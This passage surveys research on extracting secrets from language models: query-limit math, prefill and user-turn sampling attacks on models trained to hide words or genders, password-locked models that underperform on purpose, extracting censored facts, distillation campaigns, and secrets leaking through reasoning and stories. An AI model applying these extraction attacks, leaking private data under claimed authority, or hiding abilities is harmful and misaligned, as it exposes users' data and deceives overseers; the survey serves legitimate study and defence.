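Limits on the number of questions are more useful if one knows how much each answer gives away. The unit is *mutual information*, which measures how far seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that the minimum number of questions is

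N = log₂(1/error) / I

where I is the information about the target in each reply, in bits. For a 1% error, log₂(100) is about 6.64. An asker would then need about 664 questions if each reply leaks 0.01 bit, and about 13 if each leaks 0.5 bit.

These figures overstate the minimum number of questions. One truthful reply can reveal a yes-or-no secret by leaking 1 bit, but the formula gives a minimum of about seven questions. The error is that the proof requires more information than the secret contains. A yes-or-no secret with equally likely answers holds 1 bit of uncertainty, and an asker who accepts a 1% chance of error can leave about 0.08 bit unresolved. The correct minimum from this argument is therefore 0.92/I, or about 92 questions at 0.01 bit per question and 2 at 0.5 bit.

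Kaneko and Baldwin's separate formula for long secrets doesn't have this problem. If the secret is one of K equally likely strings, the asker needs at least

N = ((1 − error) × log₂ K − 1) / I

A random twenty-character password made of letters and digits holds about 119 bits of information. If each reply reveals 0.5 bit, recovering the password with a 1% chance of error takes at least 234 questions, or about 11,700 if each reply reveals 0.01 bit. Limiting the number of questions therefore protects a long random key much better than a fact with two possible values.

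Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini, for the inverse relation between leakage and the number of questions an attack needs. The attacks sought system prompts, harmful answers, or articles that the researchers had trained a model to forget, but on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini they sought only harmful answers. When the attacks learned from earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of questions needed. On a logarithmic plot, where an exact inverse relation has a slope of −1, the slopes lay between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request showed no such pattern.

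Some of this agreement may come from how they measured leakage. They estimated how much information a reply gives about whether the attack has succeeded, and they judged success from the reply itself. Rare successes make both the leakage estimate small and the number of tries large, so the two would tend to move in opposite directions anyway.

The practical comparison doesn't depend on the theory. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand questions. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who also saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. Elsewhere, the paper inconsistently gives the reduction from showing both as roughly tenfold. With either figure, a limit of a few hundred questions could stop an attacker who sees only the answers but fail against one who also sees the reasoning.

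### Using a secret without saying it

Many assistants can't simply refuse to handle private information, because their work requires it. A program that books flights, for example, needs the passenger's passport number. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 500 sets of documents such as identity cards, payslips and contracts. For each set, one request required the model to pass a private value to a tool, and another asked for that value in plain words.

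| Model | Tasks completed | Private values disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 73.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.6% | 61.6% |

Every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks disclosed over 73% of the values. But the instructions in this round contained nothing about privacy, and the documents were part of the user's own message. A model that repeats a passport number to the person who supplied the passport is arguably behaving correctly. Some models disclosed less partly because they read scanned documents poorly.

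The rounds with privacy instructions are more relevant. Moon and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions and, for some models, also let a program revise them to improve both privacy and task completion. Stricter wording reduced disclosure, but the models completed fewer tasks, and no combination did well on both. Under the best instructions for each family of models, pressure tactics such as claiming urgency mostly made the models more careful. Claiming authority was more effective at getting them to disclose information. With company documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed 26.4 percentage points more when the request described the user as authorised, and GPT-5 disclosed 18.8 points more.

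Moon and colleagues argue that no instruction or training can fully prevent leaks. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called *softmax*, which never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. They assume that at each of N positions in an attack, the chance of triggering a leak is at least some fixed positive number ε. The chance of at least one leak is then at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches 100% as N grows. Instructions and training can reduce ε, but not to zero.

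The calculation is correct, but softmax doesn't justify the assumption that the probabilities share a fixed minimum above zero. It guarantees only that each one is above zero. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1% at the first position and halves at every position after that. The chance never reaches zero, but the total can't exceed 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which is 2%, however long the attack lasts. The theorem also assumes that a model able to use a private value for a task can be triggered into revealing it, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove.

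Another problem with the softmax argument is that it also applies to a model that has never seen the secret, since that model gives every string some probability too. If such a model picks twenty letters and digits at random, it prints a particular password about once in 7 × 10³⁵ tries. If it guesses a four-digit PIN at random 10,000 times, it has a 63% chance of being right at least once. By the theorem's standard, even this model would leak the PIN. Yet its output wouldn't reveal the PIN to the asker, because a list of random numbers doesn't show which one is right. An asker who could test PINs elsewhere would do just as well guessing without the model.

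So the chance that a secret appears in the output is the wrong thing to measure, and even reducing it to zero wouldn't protect the secret. A system could block every token of a passport number and still let the model reveal the digits through a riddle or yes-or-no answers.

### Comparing two secrets

A better test is whether the output depends on the secret. An evaluator gives the system secret A, has someone question it, and records everything the questioner can see. The evaluator then replaces A with B, changes nothing else, and repeats the test. If, for every way of questioning the system, each possible record has the same probability with A as with B, nobody can tell A from B by asking. Full protection requires this to hold for every pair of possible secrets.

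A model that guesses PINs at random passes, because its guesses don't depend on the real PIN. A model that repeats a password the user typed in also passes, because it prints the same text in both cases. Cywiński and colleagues' model, which hides the user's gender, fails because its advice depends on that gender.

Where the outputs differ, the size of the difference shows how much an asker can learn. If A and B are equally likely at first, the best possible guess after seeing the output is right with probability

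½ + d/2

where d is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of outputs. Suppose that a system answers "yes" to some innocent question 60% of the time if the secret is A, and 40% of the time if it is B. Then d is 0.2, and one answer lets the asker guess correctly 60% of the time.

Repetition makes this much worse. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the asker needs twelve more of one answer than of the other (1.5¹² ≈ 130). The correct answer's lead grows by about one every five replies, so this takes roughly 60 questions. Each reply carries about 0.029 bit, and for that value Kaneko and Baldwin's first formula would give a minimum of 229 questions.

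A developer can limit in advance how much a model's replies differ between two possible secrets. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* recommends that AI safety learn from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. Its usual form limits how much more likely any result can become when one person's data changes. For two secrets, the rule would be that no reply is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. After k replies, the ratio is at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, a hundred replies can change even odds to at most 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of guessing correctly. After a thousand replies, the limit is about 22,000 to 1, which is too weak to protect the secret. A guarantee of this kind must therefore include a maximum number of questions, and it fails if an attacker can get around the maximum by opening new accounts.

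Some systems must reveal a little about a secret to work. When a login page rejects a wrong password, it rules out one possibility, so its output has to depend on the correct password. For such a system, it is fair to compare only secrets that give the same permitted results, such as two passwords that would both make the page reject what the user typed.

The comparison is easy to run on a system prompt, because the developer only has to swap one line of text and sample the replies. It is much harder for a fact the model learned in training. The developer would need to train several models on each version of the fact, since two training runs can produce different models even from the same data.

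Sampling also can't reveal differences for prompts that nobody tries. To cover every prompt, the developer needs an argument based on the system's design. The simplest design keeps the real value away from the model, for example by giving the model a placeholder that a separate tool later replaces. If nothing computed from the real value comes back to the model or the user, the replies can't depend on it, whatever the prompt.

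## 2024–2026: Drawing out knowledge that a model was trained to deny

Since 2024, researchers have tested elicitation methods by training secrets into models. Because they know each secret in advance, they can count how often each method reveals it. Without a planted secret, an evaluator who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no secret or the questions were poor, and an evaluator who is told a secret may not know whether it is real.

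A secret that researchers add through brief training may be easier to extract than one that arises in other ways. Some later work therefore tests the same methods on models that companies trained to withhold facts for their own reasons.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid abilities instead of facts. They trained models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming test, a model with seven billion parameters imitated one with a billion. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the problem. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that other out-of-place sentences would not unlock the model's full ability.

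The password works like the secret key in Ball and colleagues' proof, in that a tester could find it only by chance. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password, mainly by *fine-tuning* the model, which means briefly training it further on examples.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But lower-quality examples from a weaker model did not raise performance to the level the password unlocked, however many there were.

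The researchers also tried rewarding the model for correct answers, without giving it examples. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

The study shows that training on a few examples can unlock a model without the password, but it doesn't establish how well a carefully written prompt would work. Correct examples in the prompt sometimes failed to unlock the multiple-choice model, but the researchers had trained it to answer badly even after seeing a correct example. They had made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks, so they consider the models a poor test of jailbreak prompts.

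### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues planted secrets to compare prompts with other methods. They trained three kinds of model:

- The taboo model plays a guessing game. It gives hints about a secret word but must never say it. The researchers made one version each for "gold", "moon" and "flag". The word itself never appeared in the training text, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints, about Olympic medals and wedding rings for instance. Another 150 conversations taught it to refuse to reveal the word.
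- The encoded-instruction model receives an ordinary question along with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The instruction might tell it to answer in Polish or as a telegram. About 43,000 examples taught it to obey such instructions, and 5,000 taught it not to reveal them.
- The gender model answers questions about health, clothes and similar topics as if the user were a woman. A second version assumes a man. It learned this from 500 examples, and learned from others to say that it can't determine the user's gender.

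The researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. They had not done this for the taboo and gender models in an earlier draft, and the training left such strong traces in those models' internal states that methods for reading the states looked unrealistically good.

They then checked that each model had learned its secret, because extraction could also fail if it hadn't. They asked the taboo model for a hint about a word of its choice, gave the instruction model 20 new encoded instructions, and asked the gender model 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret written in the prompt.

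### How the auditor guessed

A smaller language model served as the auditor. It received the type of secret to look for, a single question and answer, and the output of the method being tested. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five came to the actual instruction.

In the harder half of the experiment, the models were asked for the secret directly and usually refused. The auditor could then use three kinds of prompts.

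The prefills started the model's reply with words announcing that the secret came next.

In *user-turn sampling*, the tester writes a refusal as the assistant, then starts the user's next message, stopping just before it would name the secret. The model finishes the message. The idea comes from an earlier audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who suggested that a model trained to keep a secret when writing as the assistant may not keep it when writing as somebody else. This is plausible because all the denials in the training data were in the assistant's replies.

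The researchers built the *many-shot* prompt from about 8,000 tokens of exchanges in which an assistant reveals one secret after another, followed by a request for the model's own secret.

| Method | Taboo word guessed | Instruction, similarity out of 100 | Gender guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Many-shot prompt | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| High temperature | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
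| Prefill | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| User-turn sampling | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |
| Best method that reads internal states | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |

The gender column is the most convincing. Guessing would score 50%, and the figures are averages over the model that assumes a woman and the model that assumes a man. A prefill that just made every model write "female" would also average 50%, because it would always be right for one version and never for the other.

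The result for the instruction shows that a prefill overcame the model's training to conceal the text. The decoding itself is less impressive, since anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool and the original Llama model could already do some of it.

The many-shot prompt may have failed because these models can read only a limited amount of text and the examples had little to do with the secrets. Examples of an assistant decoding Base64 worked better on the instruction model in an early trial. The researchers left them out of the main test because a real auditor would not know to write them.

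Small changes in a prefill's wording greatly affected its success. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten prefills on the gender model, all of which announced the user's gender. Success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and half scored within six points of guessing. An auditor who tried only one of that half could have concluded that the model had no secret. The researchers picked the best prefill on one set of questions and scored it on another, so its high score in the table isn't just luck.

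### When the model makes up a secret

Prefills hardly worked on the taboo model, although it rarely refused. It usually gave a wrong word, often "secret" itself. In this experiment, a wrong word only made the auditor's answer incorrect, but a real investigator might have reported it as a discovery.

The main objection to methods that put pressure on a model is that a model with no secret will probably give an answer too. A prefill stops at a point where almost any continuation names something, and a user's message that stops just before the answer has the same effect. A fluent reply therefore shows that the prompt got past the refusal, but not that the content is true.

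One way to check an extraction method is to run it on the model as it was before the secret was added. If the original model gives the same answer, the answer comes from the prompt or from the model's ordinary behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues made this comparison for the methods that read internal states. When the taboo model gave hints normally, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone, and 84.0% of the time when it was also given the words that the model's middle layers favoured. With the same kind of information from the original model, it guessed the word 19.4% of the time, less often than with the hints alone. They give no such comparison for prefills. For the gender model, comparing two versions with opposite secrets serves much the same purpose.

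A company can usually run this test because it keeps earlier versions of its models. Outsiders normally don't have access to those versions, so they have to compare repeated answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with system prompts. But the taboo model often gave the same false answer, "secret", so agreement between samples isn't enough to confirm that an answer is correct.

Getting the same answer from different kinds of request is better evidence. The researchers noticed that the taboo model occasionally gave the right word in a foreign language, so they asked for it in 20 other languages. The model still refused, but combining the request with a prefill raised the success rate dramatically. They think training suppressed the English word "gold" but not the idea of gold, which they see as a quirk of how they trained this model. Still, a model that gives the same word in many languages is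 less likely to be making it up.

### Facts about China

Tests on secrets that researchers planted don't show whether the methods work on other secrets. *AuditBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for comparing auditing techniques, still uses models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. Casademunt and colleagues chose Chinese open models because the models' developers had already trained them to avoid or misstate certain facts.

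The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong, Taiwan and COVID, and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning their methods and 90 for testing them. They scored refusals between accurate and false answers, so the selection favoured questions that produced false statements. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers about China in general.

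To get a list of true facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct, which left more than 1,500. One is that China detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for his part in Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. Many of the facts are names, dates and events that anyone can look up, which partly answers the objection that American models decided what is true about China.

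Each method then produced ten replies per question, and Gemini marked whether a reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. The table gives the averages for single replies. The smaller model is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| Method | Facts mentioned, larger model | Replies with a falsehood, larger model | Facts mentioned, smaller model | Replies with a falsehood, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
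| Ordinary question | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Few-shot prompt | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Prefill | 52.3% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| User-turn sampling | 46.6% | 40.6% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| No chat template | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |

Telling the larger model to be honest brought out more facts but hardly reduced the falsehoods. The smaller model, when told to act as a neutral encyclopedia, gave fewer false replies, but its refusal rate doubled from 17.6% to 35.4%.

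The few-shot prompt contained 16 questions that had nothing to do with China, with truthful answers the model had given earlier. This was the best way to get facts out of the larger model in a single reply. Random conversations also helped considerably, so the honesty of the examples probably wasn't the main reason it worked. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the training to censor may have less effect late in a long conversation than on a first question. Adding more examples didn't help, and the answers started to become less accurate at 32 examples.

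Sampling without the chat template produced the fewest falsehoods from the larger model. The prompt was a document that quoted an evasive answer, described it as censored and introduced an unbiased one, which the model then wrote. Because the prompt also described the kind of answer that should follow, some of the improvement may come from that description rather than from removing the template's markers.

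A model could also respond to such a prompt by inventing abuses to contradict the official account. The falsehood count would include an invention only if it contradicted a fact on the list. But Gemini also rated the overall accuracy of each reply, and the larger model's average rose from 42.8 to 62.9 out of 100, which would be unlikely if the model were mostly making things up.

User-turn sampling worked well on the planted secrets but failed here. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, which explains its low rate of falsehoods. The larger model finished the user's message, then wrote a reply and censored it as usual. Because it had returned to the assistant's role, this isn't a clean test of the idea that secrecy is tied to that role. The success of a prompt that asks for an "unbiased" speaker gives the idea some support.

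### Larger models, reasoning and remaining falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also tried the two most promising prompts on three larger Chinese models. These figures show how many of the facts came out when the researchers pooled ten replies:

| Model | Ordinary question | Few-shot prompt | No chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
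| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

More capable models were not better at withholding these facts. On ordinary questions, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a similar share of the facts per reply to the smaller Qwen3 model (14.8% against 14.1%), but it revealed nearly all the listed facts when the prompt changed.

Turning on reasoning made little difference to the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy rating, which was 42.8 without reasoning and 42.1 with it. This fits the expectation that written steps help little when a model has already stored the answer. The comparison is less clear for the smaller model because it writes out some reasoning even when the researchers try to switch it off.

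No method removed all the falsehoods. In the best result, from DeepSeek-R1 without the chat template, 5.6% of replies still contradicted a fact on the list. GPT-4.1 mini contradicted the list in 3.9% of its replies, even though the list came from its own answers, so some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary mistakes.

The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. The researchers showed the larger Qwen3 model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did only slightly better, at 89.8% and 6.1% respectively. These figures exclude answers that were hard to classify.

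Presenting the answers as another model's work made a large difference. When asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model said yes for 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. A tester with several conflicting answers could try asking the model about each one in a new conversation. This needs no special access, but it would not help with a secret that the model also denies when judging answers.

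### The document about Claude's character

In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a document that Anthropic had used in training while he was trying to extract the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5. According to Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), Weiss knew that Claude models since Claude 4 tended to make up sections at the start of their system prompts, but this output mentioned a section called "soul_overview", which sounded unusually specific. He eventually obtained a text of about 14,000 tokens describing Claude's character and values.

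Weiss at first suspected that the model had invented the text, so he regenerated one response ten times. The only difference he found was that one version left out a remark in parentheses. Such close agreement is much stronger evidence against invention than the similar self-descriptions that Zheng and colleagues collected with JustAsk. If a model invented a 1,000-token text and gave each token a probability of 99%, it would repeat the whole text exactly only about once in 23,000 tries (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes random sampling, since greedy decoding would repeat an invented text too.

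Repetition could show at most that the text was stable, not what Anthropic had used it for. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, later confirmed the discovery on X. Futurism quotes her as saying that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". The phrase "based on" does not specify how closely the extracted text matched the original.

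On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it has over 35,000 tokens and that the text Weiss found was not in the system prompt. Claude must therefore have reproduced that text from its weights. The published version is more than twice as long as Weiss's, so differences between the two could come from later changes by Anthropic or errors by Claude.

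### Methods that need more than a chat window

Weiss worked on a commercial model, but some of the best-scoring methods in the controlled experiments require access that commercial services may not offer. Completing the user's turn requires a service that lets the tester stop partway through a user's message and have the model continue it, which Cywiński and colleagues call a non-standard form of access. Sampling without the chat template may also be unavailable, because commercial services usually add the template's markers themselves. Anyone who runs an open model can use both methods.

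Some services allow prefills, but prefills work less well on models that always reason before answering. The smaller Qwen3 model produced reasoning even when the researchers inserted the marker that ends reasoning, so their opening words no longer led straight to an answer. Fine-tuning, which unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models, is possible only where a company lets customers train its model, and methods that read internal states need access to the weights.

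A tester who can only send messages can still use few-shot prompts, honesty instructions, requests in other languages and repeated questions. On the planted secrets, the ones Cywiński and colleagues tested did little better than direct questions. On the censored models, a few-shot prompt worked about as well as any other method, including on DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning switched on. A method that fails on one kind of secret may work on another, so a tester who doesn't know what a model is withholding cannot reliably choose a method in advance.

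## 2025–2026: Secrets that escape through reasoning text and ordinary answers

A model can refuse to state a secret and still reveal it. Since 2025, researchers have looked for secrets in the reasoning that models write before they answer, and in ordinary replies that never mention the secret. An ordinary reply can leak the secret if the secret affects what the model writes.

### Private data in the reasoning

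Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested whether private data is safe in a model's reasoning, which users often don't see. They used open models acting as personal assistants.

In the main test, the prompt contained an invented person's profile with 26 items, such as age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. The model had to decide whether to share one of the items, such as age, which a doctor needs to know but a restaurant doesn't. The prompt also told the model to use placeholders for private data in its reasoning. Of the eight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of cases and the others in about 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained private data.

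The researchers read 100 reasoning texts that leaked information. About three quarters of the leaks were simple recall. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model wrote it down before considering whether to share it.

Private data in the reasoning can reach the user by accident. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give the user's age, began reasoning again after the marker that ends reasoning, wrote that the user was 41, and refused again. Judging by typical opening words such as "Okay", reasoning appeared in 5.55% of answers, and in 26.4% of the worst model's answers.

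An attacker can also ask a model to repeat its reasoning. Green and colleagues tested two instructions, one to repeat any text in the context that started like reasoning and one to repeat the system prompt. In 24.7% of cases on average, the first revealed at least one private item that the second did not. The profile was already in the prompt, so the reasoning gave the attacker another copy of the same data.

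Among 100 final answers that leaked information, the most common problem was that the model misjudged what the task required (39.8%). Repeated reasoning accounted for 9.4%.

### Longer reasoning

Green and colleagues also made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they kept it going by replacing its end marker with a phrase such as "But, wait". Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers more private by an average of 9.85 percentage points. But the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by 12.35 points, so longer reasoning protects the user only if nobody else can read the reasoning text. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld items that the task required.

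*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) found a similar pattern. The test gave models a system prompt for an organisation such as a hospital or a tax office, with three invented people's records and a rule that each person may see only their own. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B leaked another person's data in 55% of its answers. With reasoning, it did so in 42% of its answers, but in 65% of replies when the reasoning was counted too. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

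When Green and colleagues replaced private items in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, privacy improved by 3.13 points but usefulness fell by 8.13. *SALT* (2025) reports less leakage in the reasoning of three open models after adjusting their internal states. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) tries to train models to better follow instructions about their reasoning.

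### Hidden reasoning as the secret

Companies may also want to keep the reasoning itself secret, partly because a competitor can use it for *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning gives the weaker model more to learn from than an answer alone because it shows the steps that led to the answer.

Google usually gives users a summary of Gemini's reasoning. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning. One instruction required the reasoning to be in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

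Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Attempts to extract Claude's reasoning were only a small part of that total. Anthropic says MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million exchanges, targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot's campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges, but it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning only in a later phase.

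OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. These accounts all come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and Anthropic uses its account to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Neither Google nor Anthropic says how much genuine reasoning the senders obtained.

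### Whether restated reasoning is the original

Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to "imagine and articulate" the reasoning behind a completed response. A model can do this by inventing plausible reasoning that leads to the answer. The invented version may leave out mistakes and abandoned attempts, or include reasons that played no part in producing the answer. If the service removes the original reasoning from the context, the model cannot copy it.

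The obvious test is to compare the restated text with the original reasoning. For a closed model, only the company can do this, and neither Google nor Anthropic reports having done so. Green and colleagues used open models, but they counted private items in the extracted text and did not measure how closely it matched the original.

Otroshi Shahreza provides better evidence that models can repeat earlier reasoning. The experiment used conversations in which the first round of reasoning contained another person's data but the answer did not. Otroshi Shahreza then removed that person's record from the system prompt, leaving the data only in the earlier reasoning, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think, an open American model, repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, did so in 2 of 22. These rates are low and may not apply to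 Claude or Gemini.

An invented explanation with correct steps may be as useful as the original to a company that wants training data, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model actually reached a decision.

### A secret word behind a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how secrets leak into ordinary writing. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. Another copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

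The secret word never appeared in a story, but the story's subject often revealed it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. The table shows how often the reader picked the right story.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its theme |
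|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

With the stronger instruction, the reader's accuracy fell well below 50% for every model except DeepSeek. The reader picks the wrong story because one that avoids music resembles "violin" less than one that avoids something else. Someone who knows this can reverse the reader's choices, which would raise accuracy for GPT-5.4 from 8.8% to 91.2%.

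But the attacker has to know when to reverse them. Telling the reader to look for themes that a story seemed to avoid raised its score to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok, but its score stayed below 50% for the other models tested. An attacker could instead calibrate the reader on stories with known secrets. The stronger instruction also reduced how often the reader could name the word without a list of candidates. With up to 20 guesses, it succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

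Most of the percentages in the table come from 420 comparisons, but there were only 15 stories per model and instruction. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in both orders and with both words. One obvious story therefore affects many comparisons, so the results are less certain than those of 420 independent trials. The four models with the highest scores also scored 60% or more with two other lists of words, which supports their results.

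### Short jokes, larger models and decoys

The reader could not detect the secrets from short jokes, scoring between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four. A secret has little room to affect a text that involves so few choices. Several models leaked secrets in longer jokes of about 450 words, but only Llama leaked them in essays of nearly the same length, perhaps because the five-paragraph format restricts what a model can write.

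Larger models seemed to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. However, each model apparently read its own stories in this comparison, so the small models may have scored low because they read poorly, not because they hid the word well. A better reader does find more leakage, as Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

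Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a different word. For Llama, this lowered the score for the real secret to 51%, while the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. The decoy instruction lowered the scores for DeepSeek and Opus by 16 to 19 points and barely lowered Sonnet's.

They suggest that a model writes towards one concept or the other, because readers named the real word in 12 of 75 stories and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. This is weak evidence, because with numbers this small there would be about a 19% chance of no overlap even if the two were unrelated.

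These tests gave the model a very short prompt in which the secret word stood out. A secret in a long system prompt with many other details might affect a story less noticeably.

### A game of guessing digits

Avoidance can also reveal a number. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested this on two models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They described the attack as a game:

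1. The attacker puts secrets of their own choosing into the public version of the model, sends it harmless requests and collects the replies.
2. The attacker uses these examples to train a *decoder*, a small language model that guesses the secret from a reply.
3. Someone else's copy of the model receives a random secret and an instruction to protect it.
4. The attacker sends this copy harmless requests and gives the replies to the decoder.

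The attacker has only black-box access. The requests that worked best asked for lists of random numbers.

The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. But the decoder recovered two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time. With four digits, it recovered the whole secret from Opus in 82% of cases and from Gemini in at most 44%, while a random guess would be right in 0.01%. With eight digits, it got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

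These are the best results from several combinations of requests and decoders, so they are somewhat optimistic, though luck can't explain 82%. The result for Opus also depends on adapting the requests. Once the decoder has guessed the first digit, the attacker asks for numbers that start with it, and so on through the last digit. With fixed requests, the decoder recovered only 44% of the secrets from Opus. Adapting the requests made the results for Gemini worse.

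The adapted attack needs only one request per digit to the assistant that holds the secret, so a limit on requests would have to be extremely low to stop it.

### Why avoiding a number reveals it

Suppose a model writes random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99 but never writes its secret, 42. In a list of 20 numbers, the gap means little, because any given number has an 82% chance of being missing. In 1,000 numbers, each should appear about ten times, and the chance that a given one is missing is

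0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

If 42 is the only number missing, it is almost certainly the secret. But a real model writes some numbers often and others rarely, so the decoder must learn which numbers that model normally leaves out.

Four-digit secrets are harder because there are 10,000 possibilities. But if the attacker knows that the secret starts with 731, only ten are left. In a list of 100 random four-digit numbers starting with 731, the chance that a given one of those ten is missing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

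This doesn't explain how the attacker finds the first digit. If a model avoided only 7314, it would still write the other 999 numbers that start with 7. Yet first digits leaked most, and the decoder found the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit secrets every time. The models must therefore change their output more broadly, for instance by also avoiding numbers that resemble the secret.

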